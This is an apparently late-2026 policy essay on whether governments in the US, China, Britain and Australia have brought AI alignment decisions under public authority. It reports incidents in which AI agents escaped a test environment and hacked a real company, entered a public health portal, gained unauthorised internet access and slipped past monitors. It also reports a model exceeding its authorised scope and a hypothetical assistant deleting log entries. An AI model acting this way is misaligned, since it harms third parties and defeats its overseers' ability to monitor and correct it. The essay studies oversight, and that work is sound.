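The developer's monitoring ought to pick up the five runs of the surgery test in which the model cancelled an appointment and deleted the log entry. The cancellations have nothing to do with hacking, biology or chemistry, but the deletions might count as unintended access to a technical system. The internal team and the auditor would then ask whether the monitoring had caught these runs and whether anyone had dealt with the problem, and if everyone did their job, the board committee would read about it.

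The accord's published terms do not entitle the government to a copy of the report or set a failure rate that would delay release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump considered it "morally binding".

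The accord still goes further than the Seoul commitments, which let each company decide which severe risks to consider and did not mention alignment. Under the accord, six companies promised to monitor alignment during training as well as after release. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A legislator who wants a federal duty to monitor alignment can now point to the signatures of the president and the companies it would bind. Until such a duty becomes law, a company that stops monitoring risks little more than embarrassment.

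On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, which explains CAISSI's name. He also asked for a federal definition of the term within 60 days. Dafoe worried most about alignment in the case of superintelligence in the ordinary sense. Applying the word to every government chatbot makes it harder to write a rule that covers only the dangerous systems.

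Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) names its four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and the head of the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. They must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump's description of the Force does not mention alignment. The report could, as two of the four leaders come from intelligence and defence, where officials should find the Action Plan's argument about unpredictable systems somewhat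 persuasive.

The US federal position is closest to separation, which treats alignment as none of the government's business. The federal government had a limited reporting duty in 2023 and none in 2025, and in 2026 it endorsed promises that resemble delegation but carry no duties. The label does not fit perfectly, because the government also put the word "alignment" in an accord and issued guidance on disobedient agents. States such as California have gone further, though Trump has tried to halt state regulation of AI.

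The evidence is weakest in the area where the US government is most active. The NSA's benchmark is secret, and its staff may well record what models do without being asked. If so, the United States is doing more about alignment than its published policy suggests, but outsiders can't check or rely on that work.

### China's warnings about control

Chinese officials have written about loss of control more dramatically than American ones. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a title that contains it may refer to accidents, foreign attacks or political stability. In October 2023 the Chinese government issued a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to always remain under human control but did not explain how to achieve this.

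The AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, went into more detail. Among the ethical risks, it listed the possibility that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. It suggested that the state register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability, and require that they be protected throughout their life cycle.

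Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and described loss of control as a possible threat to human survival. On the first test, then, China clearly names the danger. The Delhi declaration, which China endorsed a few months later, avoided such terms.

But both versions are guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking a law. The 2024 text also presents loss of control mainly as a risk that might come with much more advanced systems, perhaps self-aware ones. The surgery's assistant did not need to be self-aware to delete its log entries. If officials wait for signs of self-awareness, they may overlook less dramatic failures that engineers can already measure.

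China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan is milder and deals mostly with cooperation, infrastructure, data and help for developing countries. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, and research to make AI more explainable and transparent. These measures would help with alignment, but the plan is a diplomatic proposal to other countries and gives Chinese developers no new duties.

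China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to cover AI, effective January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision, but it doesn't require developers to test for misalignment.

### Binding rules about prescribed values

Chinese law is much firmer about content. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content such as incitement to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

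In 2024, TC260 explained in a technical document how providers should test themselves. Providers should write large banks of questions, draw a random sample and count the failures.

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid the listed content risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
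| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 300 questions | no more than 5% refused |

A national standard on the same lines replaced this document in November 2025.

A model must reach these numerical results before launch, but the provider can choose how. EU and California legislators have set nothing comparable for misalignment. The last row prevents a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything. The thresholds are not very demanding, however. A model that answered 15 of 300 forbidden questions would still pass, with the same 5% failure rate as the surgery's assistant.

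Whether this is a rule about alignment depends on whose intentions count. A Chinese company that wants to sell a legal product intends its model to refuse certain questions, and making the model do so reliably is an alignment problem. The company can use the same training methods as an American company that wants its model to refuse requests for nerve gas instructions. In that sense, the Chinese state already enforces alignment with goals that the state has set.

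It should not count for much, for two reasons. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, so a filter outside the model can block some of the prohibited content, and the model itself may be no better aligned than before. The tests also resemble a safeguard evaluation more than a propensity evaluation, so an assistant could state party doctrine correctly and still act wrongly in other ways, such as by cancelling the wrong patients' appointments.

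The rules also exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. The exemption suits the goal of censorship, since an unreleased model can't influence public opinion, but it leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because a company might use a misaligned model in its own research for months before releasing anything.

On paper, TC260 handles both kinds of control. It wrote the content tests and the framework that warns of machines seizing power, and the CAC guides its work in this area, so China does not need a new institution to add a test for deception. A 2023 draft of the content document included an instruction for providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The draft attached no test or pass mark to that instruction, whereas officials did set figures for content, the risk they understood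 and cared about most.

China has had the staff, the legal power and a testing procedure for several years, and its record counts against the hope that a state able to specify AI behaviour would go on to control misalignment. Critch might answer that nobody had a reliable test for deception that TC260 could have adopted. That was a fair excuse in 2023, but a weaker one after AISI began publishing its methods.

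### The Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has no power to regulate and has mainly represented China in discussions abroad. This arrangement lets Beijing take part in scientific meetings without putting any one agency in charge of alignment, but the association may not be able to tell foreign officials the government's view.

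Some members do relevant technical work. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of models for strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between agents, as well as for help with cyberattacks and weapons. It reported that no model had crossed its most serious thresholds. These tests are closer to AISI's work than to CAISSI's mandate. But the laboratory also develops AI models, and publishing a study differs from testing for a regulator.

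China's approach to the values it prescribes is best described as delegation. The state sets duties, companies choose how to meet them, and officials can keep a service off the market. On loss of control, the state has named the risk and funded institutions that study it, but has only advised developers. This goes further than separation, because official drafters plainly treat the subject as a matter for policy, but it falls short of delegation because they have imposed no duty.

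Here too, outsiders may not see the framework's full effect. Chinese officials can give a company instructions without publishing them, and a company has good reason to obey guidance from a body close to its regulator. Such guidance might therefore be closer to an order in China than it would be in the United States. It is plausible that the framework matters more than its legal status suggests, but this doesn't show that any company has changed a model because of it, and public examples are lacking.

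### What the two governments tell each other

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of this directly. Their officials talked about AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng did the preparatory work, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Economic officials thus lead the AI talks on both sides, and they also have to negotiate over tariffs and chip exports.

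Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

Bessent explained the purpose in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both aims could cover alignment. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models would be particularly useful, because it should help both countries without giving either a better weapon.

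The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This seems to widen a November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the written statements after the talks did not mention the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported broader wording from Xi, who told Trump that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

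A human decision-maker reduces the danger only if that person understands the situation. Suppose an officer must approve every strike but relies on a model to summarise the intelligence, and the model leaves out a report that the target is a hospital. Both governments could still say that they kept their word, because the officer made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments set clear limits on which decisions people must make. Such limits would not prevent a model from giving those people a misleading summary.

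The two leaders' wider intentions are hard to judge. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an agenda for the dialogue, a shared test or a definition of a serious incident. It is also unclear whether the November exchange was a separate meeting or only part of the summit.

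A more basic problem with the incident channel is that the US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, and no federal law requires developers to report that a model deceived its testers. Biden's order would have given the Commerce Department at least some of these results. Under the current arrangements, a company could find such behaviour, tell its board committee and keep every promise in the accord without informing the government.

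## Did the incidents of 2026 bring alignment decisions under public authority?

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company and got into a public health portal, and one of its new models failed tests of whether it would keep to its task. Each time, somebody had to decide whether to keep training or selling the models. The fifth test is whether a public authority made those decisions and, if so, whether it was because of how the models behaved.

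### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was attacked from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI had asked the agents to hack within a test of their skills, but they attacked a real company. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* says they used an unknown bug to leave the test environment while trying to get the answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

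*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming Astra model and was pausing some work on it. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions both the breach and Astra's abilities, so the models' conduct was only part of the reason. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

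OpenAI also tightened its internal rules. According to Help Net Security, staff should now pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI chose the time limit and decided when it had enough evidence to start the large run, though a regulator might well have asked for something similar.

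The next incident came within weeks, on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that they found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, resumed training on 1 October and announced the resumption on 23 October.

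The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route, and OpenAI itself judged the result good enough. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of agent actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this.

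### An agent in a health portal

In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about this in September, and the matter reached a parliamentary hearing.

For about three months, Australian officials could have learned of the access only by detecting it themselves. OpenAI may not have known about it either. It had been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face breach, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. If that review uncovered the Medicare case, OpenAI may have told the government fairly promptly after discovering it, but it would have taken months to learn what its own agent had done.

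Access alone doesn't prove misalignment. If a practice manager told her surgery's AI assistant to "find the patient's details wherever they are" and it logged in to a hospital's records, her instruction would be partly to blame. An agent that entered the records during an unrelated task would be better evidence of misalignment.

The Australian government was involved as the owner of a portal and had no part in deciding whether OpenAI should train or release the model behind the agent. A parliamentary hearing can embarrass a company and give legislators reasons to act, but it can't block a model's release. In November the government announced its plan for a regulator of frontier AI companies. The timing suggests that the incident contributed, although the plan may have had other causes. If Parliament passes a strong version, Australia will be the clearest case of an incident leading to new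 public powers.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An assistant with this fault, if asked to tidy up Tuesday's appointments at a doctor's surgery, might also rearrange Wednesday's.

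This was the year's clearest decision about alignment. OpenAI held the model back because of how it tended to behave, before it could harm any customer. Dafoe wanted institutions to encourage this kind of caution before deployment.

But the institution in this case was OpenAI, which ran the tests and decided what the results meant. The public found out from a newspaper. American state laws would have prevented the release only if OpenAI's own published framework did. Under the EU's Code, signatories commit to hold back models whose risks they judge unacceptable, so OpenAI may have had a European duty to hold this one back, but that duty would have depended on its own judgement.

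The decision also made sense for both safety and sales. Few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and that misbehaved only in its research.

By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. AISI had tested it, but no public body had to agree that the fault in its predecessor was gone.

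### Nobody ordered the pauses

No law or agency appears to have compelled any of the main pauses of 2026.

| Company | What it held back | When | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some work on Astra | From early August | Possible critical hacking abilities |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |
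| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January 2027 | Better security and alignment |

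The European Commission gained its enforcement powers about three weeks after the breach, but there is no public sign that it used them in any of these cases.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation into AI developers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the investigation was industry-wide and included OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that it concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The breach therefore did not prompt the investigation, though it may have changed what investigators ask about.

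The FTC usually asks whether a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. That standard could cover a developer that called its agents safe when its own tests showed otherwise. It fits less well if a company is honest about a misaligned model and uses it only in its own laboratory. By early December, the probe had led to no publicly known order affecting training or release.

Public pressure may still have influenced the companies. OpenAI knew that legislators were watching, and a pause was probably less damaging to the company than a strict new law would have been. Officials can also influence companies without a formal order, as the White House apparently did in September when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI. But there is no public record of officials making such a request because a model had disobeyed its developer.

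### The companies ask for rules

Some of the strongest demands for public control came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed. They suggest it may be good to start with rules in one country. They answer the objection that China would catch up by arguing that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so a slower American frontier would slow China too. That is plausible for companies that follow closely behind, but much less so for a rival that makes its own discoveries.

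Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for outside evaluators inside companies, joint work by governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and talks with China. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same month, according to Reuters. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out its five elements:

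- risk assessments for a model's internal training and use, as well as its release
- compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can help improve later models
- the power to block training or use when a model's capabilities pass set limits without matching progress in safeguards

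The last proposal would give a government what the fifth test requires. It seems to go further than Anthropic's earlier draft law, which left the decision to a judge.

The waiting period is meant to keep people involved when models help build their successors. It would give testers two or three months to find out whether a model sabotages research before the company relies on it for research. This might delay AI progress by less than that, because people and older models could continue the work in the meantime. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

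He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to areas such as alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to join them. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a six-week delay is a real competitive sacrifice.

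In February, Anthropic had said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. By November it was delaying a model even though, according to Amodei, its rivals were close. The delay is to the company's credit, but nobody could have predicted it from the company's policy, and the next change could be toward less caution.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They suggested measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ greatly in how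 well they obey. OpenAI partly allows for this by proposing that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

OpenAI's better argument concerned its own pause in training, which it had made to its own disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI was describing the race between developers that Dafoe had described, as one of the competitors.

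The companies have their own interests here. Anthropic had gone public about two weeks before the essay, and Amodei paired his safety proposals with tighter export controls that would hold back Chinese competitors. But he also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new law. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

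Other critics think Amodei asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". A ban would spare officials the difficult judgement of whether a given model is aligned enough, but they would have to decide, before anyone built them, which models would be too powerful to control.

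Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made a federal safety law more likely, according to The Business Times. All of these measures are still proposals.

### Britain's turn on 30 November

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, on the day Amodei's essay appeared. He was already planning an AI agreement in September, when Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he wanted to pursue it during Britain's turn leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and to present the country as an honest broker. In November he made the case much more urgently, citing an assessment by the government's own testers.

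The assessment was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a four-page letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They dated it 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its main points. The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also thought that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

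Their central conclusion was that AI might outpace people's efforts to supervise and control it if nothing changed, though they were "highly uncertain". This is a forecast rather than a measurement, made by people who test the models, including some that acted against outsiders in AISI's own July evaluation. Other experts could reasonably expect safety techniques to improve faster. But a government can accept that nobody has shown these techniques will work on stronger systems without accepting the forecast or having a view on when those systems will arrive.

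Burnham told the committee that the world was at a tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and followed up that evening with the *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails he wants urgent international agreement on.

The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks. The last is that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

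The first guardrail opens with something close to a plain-English definition of alignment. No summit text stated it so simply, and a head of government placed it ahead of transparency and misuse. The rest of the guardrail covers monitoring and control, in case the AI does not do what people want. It is unclear who "we" are, just as the Bletchley declaration did not specify whose intent counts.

News reports soon stopped distinguishing alignment from human control. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the first guardrail as keeping humans in control and able to identify problems and intervene. Downing Street encouraged this reading by putting human control in its own headline. If negotiators keep only the language about control, the compact will call for supervision from developers and omit alignment, much as the Seoul ministers'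 practical proposals did.

None of the guardrails includes a power to stop a model. Experts may check, developers must report, and someone may "step in", but Downing Street does not say that a government would do so. So the head of an AI company asked for governments to have more power over his industry than the British prime minister asked for on the same day.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit on 27–28 November 2027, but he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain is offering its expertise to other countries. The standards could be worth more than the declaration if they included a shared propensity test and a way to compare results.

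The politics look difficult. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and the larger summit groups of 2025 and 2026 left misalignment out of their declarations. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with a September post in which President Trump claimed that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump has since endorsed the White House Accord, so he might accept a compact based on voluntary standards that American companies already like, but such a compact would probably change little.

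Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays an analysis by Politico from early December, also lists as obstacles China's ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and pressure from technology companies. Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to win rich countries' support for stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The comparison makes the present plan look slightly more promising than it is, because Brown's colleagues had just watched banks fail, while most voters have not noticeably lost anything from the AI incidents of 2026.

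Burnham came to take AI seriously only recently, but his interest can still be useful, especially because he runs the government. He admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and he called it "unbelievable" how much the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July. Enikos reports that colleagues who know more about technology scorned the remark in WhatsApp chats.

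Much of the urgency of his warning came from a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He said AI tools had enabled the attack, and that reports of AI-assisted attacks in November outnumbered those of the previous six months combined. But nobody had established who was responsible, and if criminals used an AI that obeyed them, the problem was misuse rather than misalignment. Some of the political support for the guardrails therefore comes from a danger that better alignment would not remove. Some of the money is also for such dangers. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but Downing Street does not give a figure for alignment.

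### No British AI law yet

No British law requires frontier developers to assess misalignment, and the government has not set a timetable for one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common international principles before further national legislation. Existing laws on data protection, equality and consumer rights apply to businesses that use AI. If a surgery's AI assistant wrongly cancelled an appointment, these laws could help the patient, but only after the harm had occurred.

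In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law with duties that match the risk. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later, the prime minister warned of a tipping point, which those regulators have neither the staff nor the powers to prevent.

The government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It will toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a British power company, the company would have to tell the authorities quickly, an improvement on the months the Medicare case took to reach the Australian government. But the duty falls mainly on the organisation under attack. As 10 Downing Street describes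 it, the bill sets no test that the agent's developer must pass before training or selling the model. Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

Parliament could act before the summit, which is a year away and may produce nothing binding. It could require developers that sell in Britain to report serious misbehaviour by their models to AISI. This would add little burden, since quick reporting is already part of the second guardrail. There is also a respectable case for waiting. Most frontier developers are American, and a British law could lead them to keep their models out of Britain, leaving AISI with less to test. Common principles might also spare companies from conflicting sets of rules.

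### A matter of state?

In 2018 Dafoe had to make the case that governments should care about alignment. One could argue that alignment became a matter of state in 2026, when a prime minister put it at the centre of his foreign policy on the advice of a state laboratory, the Australian government promised a regulator, and the leaders of the largest AI companies asked for binding rules.

However, companies made every decision to stop or hold back a model in these cases. Governments found out afterwards, or were involved only because an agent had entered their systems. They responded with hearings, an investigation and plans. States often begin to regulate a new danger this way, and Britain's rules for offshore platforms also followed a disaster. But a government that learns of an incident months later can do little more than react.

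The second reading fits the evidence better. On the fifth test, no public authority is known to have stopped, delayed or set conditions on a frontier model because of evidence that it was misaligned. Officials may have applied pressure in secret, but that would be a poor form of public authority, because outsiders could not tell what standard they had applied.

The main change is that lack of interest no longer explains why alignment decisions remain outside public authority. The British government has stated in writing that safety techniques may not keep up, and Amodei has asked for a law under which his own models could be blocked. Yet Anthropic's delayed pretraining is due to begin in January, and no government has to agree first that the company's alignment work has gone well enough.

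## Did the framing shape policy, or do other explanations fit better?

In November 2026, 10 Downing Street asked for AI that "does what we want", eight years after Dafoe listed misalignment among the problems for institutions to deal with. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because a prime minister who had never heard of Dafoe might ask for the same thing after reading that an AI agent had broken into a company. If the framing shaped policy, it should have reached officials by some route and led them to do something they would not otherwise have done.

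### From a footnote to Downing Street

The framing's most visible route into policy is through people. In the first footnote of his 2018 agenda, Dafoe thanks 39 people for comments, conversations and related work. Two of them, Irving and Jade Leung, later held senior posts at AISI.

Leung has the closest tie to the framing. She helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the group behind the agenda, and was its head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. BusinessCloud dates that job to 2017–2020. She worked on governance at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, as Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) reports, and then became AISI's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair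 of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in setting up AISI. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair.

Irving came from the technical side, having led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced him as AISI's research director in February 2024, and he started in April. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving calls his new job "technical work motivated by policy". He thought that safety research was progressing too slowly, that the market pushed companies to put speed before caution, and that governments could help them coordinate. This is very close to Dafoe's account of races between developers, but Irving doesn't mention Dafoe and could have reached the same view by working at two of the competing companies.

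Paul Christiano is a weaker link between the framing and policy. Dafoe's footnote does not name him, and Christiano's own 2019 diagram put some governance inside alignment. NIST (2024) announced on 16 April that Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, was joining the US AI Safety Institute as its head of AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) introduced him as an AI "doomer" who had once put the chance of doom at 50%. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* described his duties as testing models for "capabilities of national security concern" and advising on reducing risks, without mentioning alignment.

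Irving had more freedom. When he arrived, most of AISI's technical work also concerned capabilities and safeguards. He had asked beforehand what he would do if others were already running the evaluations. Somebody replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. AISI started a safety case team shortly after he joined, and according to *Reflections on AISI*, safety cases at first took up about 80% of his technical advising.

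This is the best evidence that one of these people changed what a government did, because AISI had apparently not planned the work until it met somebody who wanted to do it. The American institute made a similar appointment, but its published work shows no similar result. The institutes also differed in other ways, including their budgets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a single hire. But it suggests that an expert's views matter much more when the institution lets him choose the research questions.

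The footnote is weak evidence that the framing shaped policy. Few people worked on AI risk in 2018, so a government looking for senior staff in 2024 would probably have found someone who knew Dafoe. People can also comment on a draft without agreeing with it. Dafoe also thanked Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now wants governments to halt frontier development.

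Having an early governance researcher in Downing Street wasn't enough to make alignment a priority either. Leung was already the adviser when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, yet AI then seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* The letter he cited in November came two months after she left the post. Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote it with one other person, was a long-term government adviser and startup founder who had become AISI's director in August, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. He did not come from the early governance literature, though he was writing for an institute that Leung and Irving had helped to build.

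### Citations and borrowed words

The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul statements and California's SB 53 do not cite Dafoe's agenda. This is very weak evidence against its influence, because declarations and laws rarely cite research. Shared vocabulary is slightly better evidence of whether the agenda influenced them.

In *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), the British government said Leung would help the country prepare for "transformative AI". Dafoe's agenda has a section with that title, where the term means AI that could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. But Dafoe took the definition from Holden Karnofsky, who then worked in philanthropy, and a press officer might use "transformative" to mean important. The rest of the announcement was mainly about growth.

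Stronger evidence of influence comes from a 2023 paper, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. GovAI lists it among Leung's publications, and Dafoe, Christiano and Yoshua Bengio were also co-authors. The paper distinguishes tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities from "alignment evaluations", which test its propensity to use them for harm. A year later, the Seoul ministers wrote about a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, and in 2025 AISI published tests under the name "alignment evaluations". Officials quite likely took this distinction from researchers in Dafoe's circle.

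However, the paper had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea may have reached governments through companies as easily as through academics. An official can also use the distinction without thinking that alignment is part of governance.

### Why governments acted when they did

The shock of ChatGPT explains the timing better than the framing does. Dafoe's agenda was published in 2018, and the British government mentioned non-aligned AI in 2021, but little followed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The next spring, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced the summit.

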